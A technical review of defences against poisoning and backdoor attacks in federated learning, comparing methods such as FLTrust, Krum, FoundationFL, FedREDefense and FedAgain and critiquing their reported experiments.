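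Most of the rival defences in the experiments lack one or both of these properties. FLAME groups the clients' models by direction and discards the smaller group, so it discards the honest clients' models when attackers are in the majority. FLTrust compares each client's update with one that the server trains on its own data. It can work against many attackers, but it penalises clients whose data differ from the server's. In most of the tests, FLAME excluded 26% to 29% of the honest clients in an average round, and in two other tests it excluded more than 60%. FLTrust excluded 10% to 23%.

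Xie and colleagues used 100 clients, 28 of them malicious, and every client took part in each of the 500 rounds. A Dirichlet distribution with a parameter of 0.1 made the data strongly non-IID. The attackers used seven methods, five to lower accuracy and two to plant a backdoor. FedREDefense caught every attacker the first time that attacker took part. It never excluded an honest client in any experiment, each of which included 36,000 honest updates (72 clients over 500 rounds).

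| Dataset | Accuracy with no attack | Lowest accuracy under attack, FedREDefense | Lowest accuracy under attack, FedAvg | Highest backdoor success, FedREDefense | Highest backdoor success, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 86.0% | 85.5% | 20.5% | 2.5% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7% | 60.6% | 11.8% | 4.0% | 92.1% |
| CINIC | 52.2% | 50.8% | 11.9% | 4.5% | 91.3% |

On CIFAR-10, they also varied the share of malicious clients from 8% to 72% and the Dirichlet parameter from 1 down to 0.05. Detection stayed perfect throughout. Accuracy fell slightly with more attackers because fewer honest clients were left to learn from. No autoencoder method has comparable results with a malicious majority, and the figures are also very good for honest clients with rare data.

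### Genuine training on bad data

A client that trains on wrong labels passes the test because it still does real training. Xie and colleagues state that their defence cannot detect data poisoning, and they measured how much damage poisoning causes despite the defence.

In Xie and colleagues' untargeted test, the attackers replaced every label with the next class and trained normally. With FedREDefense in place, accuracy was 73.0% on Fashion-MNIST, 53.0% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CINIC, 8 to 13 points lower than without an attack. In a targeted version, attackers relabelled class 0 as class 2 (aeroplanes as birds, in CIFAR-10). Overall accuracy barely changed, but the model classified 18% of the aeroplanes as birds. An unattacked model would also make this mistake sometimes, but the paper does not report how often, so it is unclear how much of the 18% the attack caused.

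They then tried an adaptive attack by clients that know the test and its threshold. The attacker trains on flipped labels and searches for the largest factor by which it can multiply its update and still pass. It tries a factor of 3, goes back if the error is too high, and halves its next increase each time. The factors it found were only between 1 and 2, but accuracy fell to 71.6% on Fashion-MNIST, 47.0% on CIFAR-10 and 38.7% on CINIC. Limiting the length of the updates that passed raised accuracy to 77.3% on Fashion-MNIST, but added less than a percentage point on the other two datasets.

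Xie and colleagues conclude that these attacks do no substantial damage, which seems too generous. The attacks lowered accuracy by about 14 points on every dataset. Min-Sum, one of the attacks that FedREDefense blocks, did less damage than that to FedAvg with no defence, lowering its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 55.1%. An attacker facing FedREDefense would do better to flip labels than to use Min-Sum.

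The backdoor results have a similar weakness. In both attacks, the clients trained on images with a hidden trigger and then multiplied their updates by three. Ordinary training would not have produced that scaling, which may be why the server caught them. A client that trained on the same images and sent its update unchanged should pass. With 28 attackers out of 100, the backdoor might survive averaging without scaling. Xie and colleagues did not test an unscaled backdoor with a trigger, so their low backdoor success rates do not show that FedREDefense would stop one.

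An attacker could also search for ten examples on which training does as much harm as possible, train on them and submit the result. The server could reproduce this update almost exactly, because it came from real training on ten examples. How much harm such an update could do is unknown.

Clients with poor data pass in the same way, whereas an honest client that adds random noise to its update for privacy may fail, because the server cannot reproduce the noise. At the average honest error on Fashion-MNIST, noise with 60% of the update's own squared length would be enough to reach the threshold:

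(0.36 + 0.6) / (1 + 0.6) = 0.6

The server would then permanently exclude that client, even though its data were sound. FedREDefense is therefore useful against clients that fabricate their updates, but checking data quality requires a separate test.

### Other ways to use synthetic data

Two later defences also use artificial images on the server. *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes AdaAggRL, which estimates what each client's data look like and checks whether those data stay the same. *SD-CSFL* (Alharbi, Kerim and colleagues, 2026) generates one set of test images and measures the certainty of each client model's predictions on them.

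| Method | Artificial data | What the server scores | Compares clients with one another? | Backdoor tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedREDefense | 10 examples per client, fitted to its update | The part of the update that training on them leaves unexplained | No | Two attacks, both with scaled updates |
| AdaAggRL | 16 images per client, fitted to the direction of its update | Similarity to the client's earlier images and to other clients' images | Yes | None that measure backdoor success |
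| SD-CSFL | Thousands of images, the same for every client | Uncertainty of the client model's predictions | Yes | Three attacks |

In AdaAggRL, the server starts with 16 blank images for each client and adjusts them for 30 steps, until the gradient they produce points as nearly as possible in the direction of the client's update. This is gradient inversion, a technique also used to recover private images from updates, though Wang and colleagues maintain that 30 steps are too few to reveal any detail. A pretrained network turns the images into lists of features, and the server measures the distance d between two such collections. It converts d into a similarity,

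S = 2 · cos(tanh(d / 2)) − 1

which is 1 for identical collections and falls towards 0.08 as they move apart.

The server compares the client's current images with its earlier ones, and compares both with the average over all clients in the round, which gives three scores. A fourth score measures how well the images reproduced the direction of the update, since the other scores mean little if the images did not reproduce it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) decides how much each score counts and sets a cut-off below which clients get no weight. The reward is the fall in the shared model's loss over the clients' data. A real server cannot observe that loss directly, so it trains the policy in a simulation and depends on how well the simulation matches the real clients and attackers.

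With 20 malicious clients out of 100, AdaAggRL kept accuracy on CIFAR-10 between 74.5% and 75.8% under four attacks. The hardest attack also used reinforcement learning, to choose its updates. Under that attack, FLTrust reached 64.5% and four other defences stayed below 12%. But according to the appendix of the paper's preprint, after the attacker had adapted to AdaAggRL, Wang and colleagues adapted AdaAggRL to the improved attack before measuring its accuracy, whereas in practice the attacker may be the last to adapt.

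Stability is also a poor sign of quality, since a client with flipped labels or a blurred camera has the same bad data in every round. Wang and colleagues found that some malicious clients produced consistently wrong images, so they scored well when compared with their own earlier rounds. Removing the comparisons with other clients weakened the defence. AdaAggRL is therefore less independent of the other clients than FedREDefense is. AdaAggRL was designed to stop attacks that lower overall accuracy, and Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, so their results don't show whether it stops a backdoor that leaves accuracy intact.

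SafeFL, from *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (2025), also depends on other clients, because its server builds artificial data from the sequence of past shared models. The server then compares the losses of the clients' models on this data. Attackers could corrupt the sequence from the start, so the server has to exclude suspicious clients in the opening rounds, before the artificial data exists. To do this, it assumes that honest models tend to cluster together.

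SD-CSFL needs nothing from the clients to make its images. The server has the image generator Stable Diffusion draw the classes in exaggerated artistic styles, which gave 14,523 pictures for CIFAR-10 and 20,475 for a collection of 525 bird species. It runs each client's model on a balanced selection and averages the entropy of the predictions,

H = −Σ_c P_c · ln P_c

where P_c is the probability that the model gives to class c. With ten classes, H is 2.30 if the model considers all of them equally likely and about 0.08 if it is 99% sure of one. The server sorts the clients by average entropy and keeps those between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

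Alharbi and colleagues tested three backdoor attacks, with 20% to 60% of 30 clients malicious, and found that their defence gave higher accuracy and lower backdoor success than the other defences. The test images contain no trigger, but the researchers argue that learning a backdoor alongside the normal task makes a model less certain on clean images too. That is plausible, but their attackers poisoned half of their local data, and poisoning less might reduce the model's certainty less.

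The percentile rule is harder to defend. It always excludes about 60% of the clients, even when all of them are honest. Alharbi and colleagues present a guarantee that false exclusions will not exceed a chosen limit, but they set that limit at 60%. They also report that with 40% attackers the rule caught every attacker while excluding only 17% of the honest clients. These figures do not fit the rule as the paper describes it. If the rule excludes 60% of the clients and 40% are attackers, it must exclude at least a third of the honest clients. It also cannot catch every attacker if they all score higher than the honest clients, because it removes only the 30% of clients with the highest scores.

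Entropy also measures how confident a model's predictions are, regardless of whether they are correct. A model trained on flipped labels that gives 99% probability to "dog" for every cat picture gets the same score as one that gives 99% to "cat". The server has the intended label for each generated picture, so it could also check whether the predictions are correct, but SD-CSFL's score does not use these labels.

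## What does the size or direction of an update tell the server?

Measuring divergence requires only arithmetic on updates the server already has, whereas autoencoders, simulated training and generated test images all require extra work on the server. Researchers have mainly measured divergence from four references, each of which leaves a different kind of attack undetected: the current shared model, the other clients' updates, the median of those updates, and an update the server computes on data it trusts.

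### Distance from the current model

The length of an update, ‖Δ_k‖, is the distance between the client's model and w_t. FedAgain, by Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues, also builds a distance into its trust weight. The best-known use of length is norm clipping, which keeps every update but shortens the long ones to a limit M:

Δ_k / max(1, ‖Δ_k‖ / M)

Clipping at M = 5 shrinks the update (30, 40) to (3, 4) but leaves the flipped update (−3, −4) unchanged. It limits how much harm one client can do, but it doesn't detect harmful updates. If nine clients send +1 and the tenth sends −20, clipping at M = 1 changes the mean from −1.1 to (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. If four of the ten clients send −1 and the other six send +1, the clipped mean is 0.2, and training slows to a fifth of its normal speed.

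Clipping shows the same strengths and weaknesses in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. On MNIST, it raised average accuracy under model poisoning from 62.4% to 77.9%. It barely reduced the average success rate of label-flipping and backdoor attacks, which was 75.6% with clipping and 76.7% with plain averaging. A lower clipping limit might have stopped more backdoors, but it would also have shortened more updates from honest clients.

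### Distance from the other clients

Blanchard and colleagues, who proved that one client can control an average, proposed a rule called Krum in the same paper. Krum scores each update by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours:

s_k = Σ_{j ∈ N_k} ‖Δ_k − Δ_j‖²

If the round has m clients and the server assumes b of them are malicious, N_k contains the m − b − 2 updates closest to client k's. The server takes the update with the lowest score as the result of the round and discards the others.

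Each score covers enough neighbours that a small group of attackers cannot make one another look trustworthy by sending identical updates. With seven clients and b = 2, each score covers three neighbours. If two attackers send identical updates, the distance between them is zero, but each attacker's score must also include its distances to two honest clients. This protection requires m to be greater than 2b + 2.

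Krum uses a single client's update, which wastes most of the round's training. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) reports that on CIFAR-10, without any attackers, Krum's error rate was 54% and FedAvg's was 16%. Multi-Krum wastes less by averaging several of the lowest-scoring updates, but the server must decide how many to keep. *FedGreed* (2025) sets this number to the true number of honest clients, which a real server would not know.

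A sum over all parameters can also hide a large change in one of them. If two honest updates differ by 0.01 in each of a million parameters, the distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker that starts from the honest average can change a single parameter by about 7, which is 700 times the usual difference, and still be 10 away from each honest update.

Attackers who know that the server uses Krum can do much more damage. In the Krum attack, they move their updates as far against the direction of training as they can while Krum still selects one of them. Cao and colleagues found that the attack raised Krum's error rate on MNIST to 90% when 10% of the clients were malicious.

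### Averages that resist outliers

A server can combine each parameter separately instead of scoring whole updates. The coordinate-wise median sorts the clients' values for a parameter and takes the middle one, or the mean of the middle two. The trimmed mean removes the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. In the example with nine updates of +1 and one of −20, the median and the trimmed mean with k = 1 both return +1.

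These averages compete with scoring because they need no trusted data or threshold for excluding a client. A client with an extreme value in one parameter also keeps its influence on the others. However, the server learns nothing about which client is bad, so it cannot tell a hospital that its camera is broken. It can obtain a score by measuring each client's distance from the median,

d_k = ‖Δ_k − median(Δ_1, …, Δ_m)‖

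but the median may be a poor reference when clients learn different things. If three honest clients send (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the median is (0, 0, 0). The shared model then learns nothing from any of them, and an idle client would get a perfect score.

This loss also appears in experiments without attackers. In *FedGreed*'s comparison, the median was up to 6.2 percentage points less accurate than the plain mean, and the trimmed mean up to 3.1 points. On CIFAR-10, Cao and colleagues found larger losses of nine and eight points.

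The median works without an estimate of the number of attackers, as long as they are a minority. The trimmed mean needs k to be at least as large as the number of attackers. If two of ten clients send −20 and k = 1, one −20 survives and the result is (7 − 20) / 8, about −1.6, while the median is still +1. Zhang and colleagues list the trimmed mean among the rules that need no limit on the number of attackers. A server can trim a fixed share, such as the 20% from each end used in *FedGreed*, but the protection fails if attackers exceed that share.

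*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) tests both a trimmed mean and a median. With four clients, the two are the same, because each averages the middle two values. With six clients, two of them coordinated attackers, the prediction error was 84.0 for the trimmed mean and 37.3 for the median. If the server again removed one value from each end, one attacker's value would have remained in every average, which would explain the trimmed mean's larger error. The median was still affected, because two low values among six shift the middle towards the lower honest ones.

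Bulyan combines Krum with a median because Krum's overall distance can miss a large change in a single parameter. As *FedGraM* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the server first uses Krum or a similar rule to select m − 2b updates. For each parameter, it then averages the m − 4b values closest to the median of those updates. Bulyan requires m to be at least 4b + 3, so with 100 clients it can tolerate at most 24 attackers. With b = 20, each average uses only 20 of the 100 clients' values, which is a serious drawback when honest clients differ. In the paper's tests on strongly non-IID CIFAR-10 data, accuracy under label flipping was 47.9% with Bulyan and 68.1% with undefended FedAvg.

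### Direction relative to a trusted update

Krum and the medians use the clients as the reference, so they cannot protect the model if most clients are malicious. Cao and colleagues designed FLTrust to give the server its own reference. Before training, the service provider collects a root dataset, a small set of clean, labelled examples. Cao and colleagues mostly used 100 examples, and point out that Google had its employees type on Gboard to produce such data.

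In each round, the server trains the shared model on the root dataset just as a client would, which gives it an update Δ_0. It then compares the direction of each client's update with that of Δ_0 by computing the cosine of the angle between them:

c_k = (Δ_k · Δ_0) / (‖Δ_k‖ · ‖Δ_0‖)

The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for the opposite direction. The server sets negative cosines to zero, and the result, max(0, c_k), is the client's trust score. Because the cosine ignores length, the server next rescales every client's update to the length of Δ_0. Finally, it averages the rescaled updates in proportion to their trust scores:

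Δ = Σ_k max(0, c_k) · (‖Δ_0‖ / ‖Δ_k‖) · Δ_k / Σ_j max(0, c_j)

Suppose three clients have cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.6. Their trust scores are 0.8, 0.5 and 0. Dividing each score by their sum, 1.3, gives trust weights of about 0.62, 0.38 and 0. If Δ_0 has length 2 and the first client's update has length 20, the server divides that update by ten before averaging. A client therefore gains nothing by lengthening its update. It also gains nothing by overstating how much data it holds, because n_k does not appear in the formula.

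Cao and colleagues tested each part on non-IID MNIST data. Keeping negative scores raised the error rate from 5% to 28% without attackers and to at least 90% under every attack. Much of this is probably due to dividing the scores by their sum. In the example, the unclipped cosines add up to only 0.7, so the weights become 1.14, 0.71 and −0.86, and they can become much larger when positive and negative scores nearly cancel. Without rescaling, a backdoor attack with greatly enlarged updates raised the error rate to 94%. Training on the root dataset alone gave an error rate of 21%, compared with 5% for the full method without attackers, so the clients' updates did improve the model.

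The main experiments covered six datasets, with 20% of the clients malicious. Krum and the trimmed mean had an advantage because the server was given the exact number of malicious clients. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The Trim attack targets the trimmed mean and the median, and the adaptive attack targets FLTrust.

| CIFAR-10 | FedAvg | Krum | Trimmed mean | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
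| Error, no attack | 16% | 54% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Error, Krum attack | 24% | 90% | 52% | 64% | 18% |
| Error, Trim attack | 81% | 51% | 72% | 75% | 20% |
| Error, adaptive attack | 90% | 58% | 69% | 82% | 20% |
| Success rate of a scaled backdoor | 100% | 7% | 96% | 96% | 2% |

FLTrust stayed close to the accuracy FedAvg reaches without an attack, even when an adaptive attack controlled about 40% to 60% of clients, depending on the dataset. These were strong results in 2020, when most other aggregation rules assumed an honest majority.

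The adaptive attack may have been weak, though. The attackers knew everything, including Δ_0, but they searched for harmful updates by taking small steps in random directions, with only 100 steps per update in a space with hundreds of thousands of dimensions. FLTrust also leaves attackers a lot of freedom, because it doesn't restrict the direction of an update's component at right angles to Δ_0, and that component can be large. If an update has length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 with Δ_0, its component along Δ_0 is 0.5 and its component at right angles is √(1 − 0.25), or about 0.87.

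FLTrust also depends heavily on the root dataset. By default, Cao and colleagues drew it at random from the same pool as the clients' training data, so it was almost perfectly representative. They then made it less representative by taking more of its 100 examples from a single class. On CIFAR-10, FLTrust still worked fairly well when 40% came from one class, with error rates of at most 27%. At 60%, the error rate reached 68% under the adaptive attack. At 80%, it reached 90% even without attackers, which is no better than random guessing. Cao and colleagues varied only the mix of classes in these tests and did not test the effect of different cameras.

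Cao and colleagues also proved that the distance between FLTrust's model and the best possible model stays bounded for any number of attackers. The proof assumes that the loss has a single minimum and that every client's data come from the same distribution as the root data. Even then, the bound contains a term of roughly

√(number of parameters / number of root examples)

For a million parameters and 100 examples, this is 100, so the bound says little about real networks.

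### Strengthening the old averages

*Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2025) argues against using a trusted dataset, on the grounds that a server rarely knows its clients' data well enough to collect one. The paper also argues that new averaging rules are unnecessary, because the median and the trimmed mean work well once the server has made the set of updates more uniform. Its method, FoundationFL, does this by adding synthetic updates.

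The server first builds two vectors. One, g_max, contains the largest value that any client sent for each parameter, and the other, g_min, contains the smallest. It then scores each client by the distance to the nearer of the two:

s_k = min(‖Δ_k − g_max‖, ‖Δ_k − g_min‖)

The client with the highest score is the farthest from both extremes. At one point the paper describes a high score as a possible sign of a malicious update, which contradicts how it uses the score. The server makes m/2 copies of that client's update, called "synthetic" updates, and takes the median or trimmed mean of the originals and copies together. With 100 clients, that client supplies 51 of the 150 values for every parameter.

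Fang and colleagues tested FoundationFL on six datasets against 12 attacks, again with 20% of the clients malicious by default. On CIFAR-10, the Trim attack raised the error rate from 25% to 79% for the ordinary trimmed mean and to 84% for the median. With the added copies, the error rates under attack were 25% and 24%. The copies also reduced the success rate of a scaled backdoor from 96% to 2% for both rules. On MNIST, error rates stayed at or below 12% with 45% of the clients malicious, but with 50% malicious the Krum attack raised them to 64% for the trimmed mean and 27% for the median.

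The trimmed-mean version still needs an estimate of how many clients are malicious. Fang and colleagues estimated this by dividing the updates into two clusters and counting the smaller one as malicious. Error rates on MNIST stayed at or below 8%, even when the server trimmed 30 clients' worth of values from each end although only 10 or 20 clients were malicious.

When the server added random vectors with the same mean and spread as the clients' updates, instead of copies, the trimmed mean often did worse than with nothing added. Under the Trim attack on MNIST, this raised its error rate from 27% to 91%. When the server used the selected update alone, without averaging, the Krum attack and the scaled backdoor each raised the error rate to 91%. The server must therefore have selected a malicious client's update in at least some rounds.

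Attackers could exploit this. Suppose six honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and two attackers send −20 and −9. The update farthest from both extremes, −20 and 1.2, is −9, so the server adds four copies of it. This moves the median from 0.95 for the original eight values to (−9 + 0.8) / 2 = −4.1 for the resulting 12. In general, if the server copies an attacker's update, bad updates outnumber good ones when more than a quarter of the clients are malicious.

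Fang and colleagues assume that attackers cannot see the synthetic updates but do know the rule and every client's update, which is enough to work out which update the server will copy. The two attacks they call adaptive come from a 2019 paper and were not designed to target FoundationFL. The good results with 45% malicious clients suggest that the tested attacks rarely exploited how the server selects that update, and an attack designed to exploit it might do much better. The claim that no new rules are needed is also debatable, because choosing one client by its distance from the extremes and giving it a third of the votes amounts to a new rule.

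### What later comparisons found

The FoundationFL paper does not compare its method with FLTrust, although Minghong Fang was a lead author of both papers. Zhang and colleagues tested FLTrust against 16 other defences, and it had the highest average accuracy under model poisoning, with 92.0% on MNIST and 72.0% on CIFAR-10. Median aggregation reached 72.5% on MNIST and 68.8% on CIFAR-10. The trimmed mean did worse than plain averaging on MNIST, at 59.1% compared with 62.4%. FLTrust also had the lowest average attack success rate for label flipping and backdoors on MNIST, at 18.8%.

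Wu and colleagues found almost the opposite. They used 500 clients, of which 10% were malicious and 10% took part in each round. The table shows the highest accuracy each method reached on CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet parameter of 1. FedGraM, their own method, discards the 30% of client models that are worst at separating a few test images, one from each class. The Fang attack is the general method from which the Krum and Trim attacks come. In Min-Max and Min-Sum, attackers push their updates in a harmful direction while keeping them about as close to the honest updates as the honest updates are to one another. Min-Max limits the largest distance to any honest update, and Min-Sum limits the total distance to all of them.

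| Method | Fang attack | Min-Max | Min-Sum | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 38.7% | 48.6% | 18.0% | 71.3% |
| Norm clipping | 68.2% | 62.9% | 12.4% | 71.9% |
| Multi-Krum | 71.9% | 72.6% | 15.3% | 71.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 66.0% | 61.1% | 66.0% | 72.4% |
| FLTrust | 37.0% | 19.1% | 36.9% | 34.7% |
| FoundationFL | 71.5% | 65.1% | 39.5% | 71.2% |
| FedGraM | 73.7% | 72.7% | 71.3% | 71.7% |

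The root data may explain why FLTrust did so well in one comparison and so badly in the other. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to a server model trained on the same distribution as the clients' data. Wu and colleagues designed FedGraM for a server with one example per class, or ten images for CIFAR-10. If FLTrust had to use a set that small, the direction of Δ_0 would have been unreliable. Wu and colleagues also had an interest in showing their own method was better, whereas Zhang and colleagues were not promoting a rival defence. FLTrust is therefore a reasonable choice for a provider that can collect a representative root dataset, but risky otherwise.

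A defence's ranking can depend heavily on the attack. Multi-Krum was among the best methods under Min-Max but did worse than no defence under Min-Sum. Malicious updates that are close to the honest ones and to one another get low Krum scores, so the server keeps them and may discard honest updates.

FoundationFL beat the trimmed mean under the Fang attack and Min-Max, but under Min-Sum it was more than 26 points worse. One would expect this if the server had copied the attackers' updates, which Min-Sum keeps near the centre of the group. Fang and colleagues had also tested Min-Sum on CIFAR-10 and reported an error rate of only 23%. However, their version of the attack raised even undefended FedAvg's error rate only from 22% to 23%, so their test could not have revealed the problem.

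## How are reconstruction error and divergence combined into one trust weight?

The shared model's error on a client's data can reveal bad images, and the length of the client's update can reveal unusual training. FedAgain (Federated Adaptive Gain via Dual Signal Trust) uses both. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues applied it in 2025 to autoencoders that spot defective images of kidney stones, and extended it in 2026 to classifiers that identify the type of stone. FedAgain gives each client a trust weight that falls as the client's error or its divergence from the current shared model rises, but it never excludes a client.

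### The expert forger

FedAgain addresses the problem of the "expert forger", a client whose camera is permanently blurred. Such a client can do harm because an autoencoder detects defects by rebuilding each image and labeling it defective if the reconstruction error is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.03, and the shared model has an error of 0.01 on sharp images and 0.05 on blurred ones. The client with the blurred camera trains on its own images until its local model also rebuilds them with an error of 0.01. If the server keeps averaging this model into the shared one, the shared model's error on blurred images may fall below 0.03, so that it classifies blurred images as normal. Its error on sharp images may stay the same, in which case a test on sharp images alone would miss the damage.

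The server needs a reconstruction error measured before local training, because a client that has trained on bad images rebuilds them about as well as any other client rebuilds its own. In FedAgain, each client measures the incoming shared model's error on its own data before training. If the shared model has learned mostly from sharp images, its error on blurred ones should be high. This stops working once the shared model begins to rebuild blurred images, because the error of a client with such images then falls, its weight rises, and the shared model learns still more about blur.

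### Multiplying error by divergence

At the start of a round, the server sends w_t to the selected clients. Client k computes the average error E_k of w_t on its own data, trains, and returns E_k together with its new model w_k. The server then computes the distance between the two models,

D_k = ‖w_k − w_t‖ = ‖Δ_k‖

and a trust score,

T_k = 1 / (E_k · D_k + ε)

where ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing each score by the sum of all scores gives the trust weights, and the new shared model is the weighted average:

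w_{t+1} = Σ_k T_k · w_k / Σ_j T_j

Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues give an example with ε = 0.001. One client has an error of 0.25 and a distance of 0.8, and another has an error of 0.5 and a distance of 0.6. The products are 0.20 and 0.30, so the scores are about 4.98 and 3.32. If these were the only clients in the round, their trust weights would be about 60% and 40%. The first client gets more weight despite its larger distance because its error is half as large.

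Because the two signals are multiplied, the server doesn't have to put them on a common scale. If every client's error doubled, every score would roughly halve and the weights would hardly change. A sum such as E_k + D_k would need a tuned factor, because an error per pixel and a distance across millions of parameters are not comparable. But in a product, a low value of one signal can offset a high value of the other. A client with an error of 1.0 and a distance of 0.2 gets the same score as one with an error of 0.2 and a distance of 1.0.

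Divergence also matters less than the formula suggests. A client's pull on the shared model is its score multiplied by its update, and when ε is small enough to ignore,

T_k · Δ_k ≈ (1 / E_k) · Δ_k / ‖Δ_k‖

The vector Δ_k / ‖Δ_k‖ always has length 1, so dividing by D_k only cancels the length of the update, much as FLTrust's rescaling does. The reconstruction error alone then determines the size of the client's contribution to the global update.

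This does protect the model against enlarged updates. Suppose nine of the ten clients send +1, the tenth sends −20, and all have an error of 0.2. The tenth client gets about a twentieth of the weight each other client gets, and the mean is 0.88 instead of the −1.1 of plain averaging. If the tenth client sends −200, the mean is still 0.89, because a client can cancel only about one honest client's update, however large its own update is.

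FedAgain has no such protection against a reversed update. The flipped update (−3, −4) is as long as the honest update (3, 4), so D_k is the same for both. E_k cannot reflect the flip because the client measures it before training. An attacker with good data therefore gets the same trust weight whether or not it reverses its update. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues mention cosine distance as an alternative for D_k, but their formula uses ordinary distance. Cosine distance between w_k and w_t would help little, because one round of training barely changes the direction of the model's weight vector.

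The formula does not use the amount of data, n_k, so a client gains nothing by overstating it. But a client with few images takes fewer training steps and tends to stay closer to w_t, which raises its weight. With batches of 32 images and one pass through the data, as in the 2026 study, 320 images give 10 steps and 3,200 give 100. If distance grew in proportion to the number of steps, the smaller client would get ten times the weight of the larger one, whereas FedAvg would give it a tenth of the larger one's weight. In practice, the steps partly cancel one another, so the effect is probably weaker.

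### Results with autoencoders

The 2025 study simulated 20 clients, six of which had corrupted images. In each of 20 rounds, the server picked 10 clients, and each of those clients trained a convolutional autoencoder for three epochs. Dataset A had 366 photographs of stone fragments taken under controlled lighting. Dataset B had 409 pictures taken through a flexible ureteroscope, a thin endoscope for the urinary tract, in conditions that imitated an operation. Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues trained separate autoencoders on cut sections of the stones, on their surfaces and on a mix of both.

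They tested the finished models on 16 kinds of corruption and reported the average change relative to FedAvg. Precision is the share of flagged images that are actually defective. The F1 score here measures how well the model detects defective images, rather than how well the method detects bad clients. AUC measures how reliably the model ranks defective images above normal ones, regardless of the threshold.

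| Change from FedAvg | Precision | F1 score | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, mixed | +14.49% | +10.20% | +2.66% | +0.80% |
| A, section | +3.45% | +3.65% | +1.77% | +0.65% |
| A, surface | +4.20% | +2.74% | +0.13% | +0.13% |
| B, mixed | −2.85% | −0.72% | +0.89% | +0.39% |
| B, section | +5.99% | +5.31% | +1.34% | +0.98% |
| B, surface | −2.05% | −0.42% | +0.62% | +0.48% |

The results do not support the abstract's claim of clear improvements for all 16 kinds of corruption, because they include no FedAvg figures for the individual kinds, and precision and F1 fell on two of the six datasets. Accuracy rose by less than 1% everywhere. On the mixed version of A, AUC rose far less than precision, so part of the large gain in precision may come from where the threshold happened to be. The paper also does not report variation between repeated runs, so the smallest differences could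 be due to chance.

FedAgain's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of corruption. At severity 4 out of 5, it was between 95.8% and 100% for four kinds of noise, but 50.0% on all six datasets for motion blur, zoom blur, reduced contrast and reduced resolution. For blur from a badly focused lens, it was 50.1% on one dataset and 50.0% on the others. The paper does not state whether half of the test images were clean, but if they were, a model that labels every image normal would score 50%.

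This is awkward for a method designed around the example of a blurred camera. Blurring removes fine detail, so an autoencoder that compresses each image into 128 numbers may reconstruct a blurred image more accurately than a sharp one. The client with the blurred camera would then report a low E_k, and FedAgain would raise its weight. The paper does not report E_k for each kind of corruption, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

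Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues plotted one example, the section images of dataset A, in which the two signals gradually separated good clients from bad ones. The two groups overlapped in round 1. By round 10, the clients with corrupted images had begun to drift towards higher error and divergence, and by round 20, the last round, the separation was clear. These clients must therefore have kept considerable influence early in training.

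### Results with classifiers

The 2026 study replaces reconstruction error with cross-entropy, a measure of how little probability a classifier gives to the correct answer. A client with v_k labelled validation images computes

E_k = −(1 / v_k) · Σ_i ln p_i

where p_i is the probability that w_t gives to the correct type of stone in image i. A probability of 0.9 contributes 0.11 to the sum and a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69. Unlike the reconstruction error of an image, this loss can also reveal wrong labels. But the results of this study are evidence about classification loss and divergence, not about reconstruction error.

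Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, for ten rounds of one epoch each. They used the six versions of datasets A and B, plus dataset C, the public MyStone collection, which was photographed with a fixed camera under controlled light. They corrupted some clients' training images with effects such as noise, blur, fog and compression, then tested the shared model on clean images. The table shows accuracy with ten clients, averaged over all seven datasets. FedMedian is the coordinate-wise median. In the label-skew row, each client holds mostly two types of stone.

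| Clients with corrupted images | FedAvg | FedMedian | Bulyan | FedAgain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, severity 3 | 75.31% | 73.98% | 75.99% | about 75% |
| 30%, severity 4 | 69.62% | 74.66% | 73.64% | 72.72% |
| 40%, severity 5 | 68.07% | 75.12% | 64.58% | 72.89% |
| 30%, severity 3, IID | 76.36% | 79.29% | not tested | 78.65% |
| 30%, severity 3, label skew | 75.31% | 73.98% | not tested | 75.00% |
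| 30%, severity 3, Dirichlet (0.5) | 68.50% | 72.90% | not tested | 71.81% |

With 40% of the clients corrupted, FedAgain was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than FedAvg and 2.2 points less accurate than the median. It beat FedAvg by 3.3 points on the Dirichlet split but was slightly behind it under label skew. With no corrupted clients, all the methods performed about equally well, so FedAgain had no obvious drawback.

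Small differences in this table mean little. The median's accuracy rose from 73.98% to 75.12% as corruption worsened, and corruption is unlikely to have caused that improvement. The paper also reports 75.31% for FedAvg and 73.98% for the median twice, once for IID data with 10% of clients corrupted and once for label skew with 30% corrupted. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so at least one description is probably wrong.

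Reyes-Amezcua and colleagues emphasise that FedAgain's results vary less than those of the other methods. Under label skew, the standard deviation was 7.3 points for FedAgain, 10.2 for FedAvg and 13.3 for the median. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in difficulty between datasets, so FedAgain's lower figure does not show that its results would be more predictable across repeated runs on one hospital network.

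They also varied the number of clients, with label skew and 30% of clients corrupted. On dataset A, FedAgain led FedAvg by 4.8 points with 5 clients (83.0% against 78.2%) and by 5.4 points with 20 (80.9% against 75.5%). On dataset B, the lead grew from 5.0 to 8.3 points. On dataset C, FedAgain trailed by 0.3 points with 5 clients and by 2.3 points with 20 (49.5% against 51.8%).

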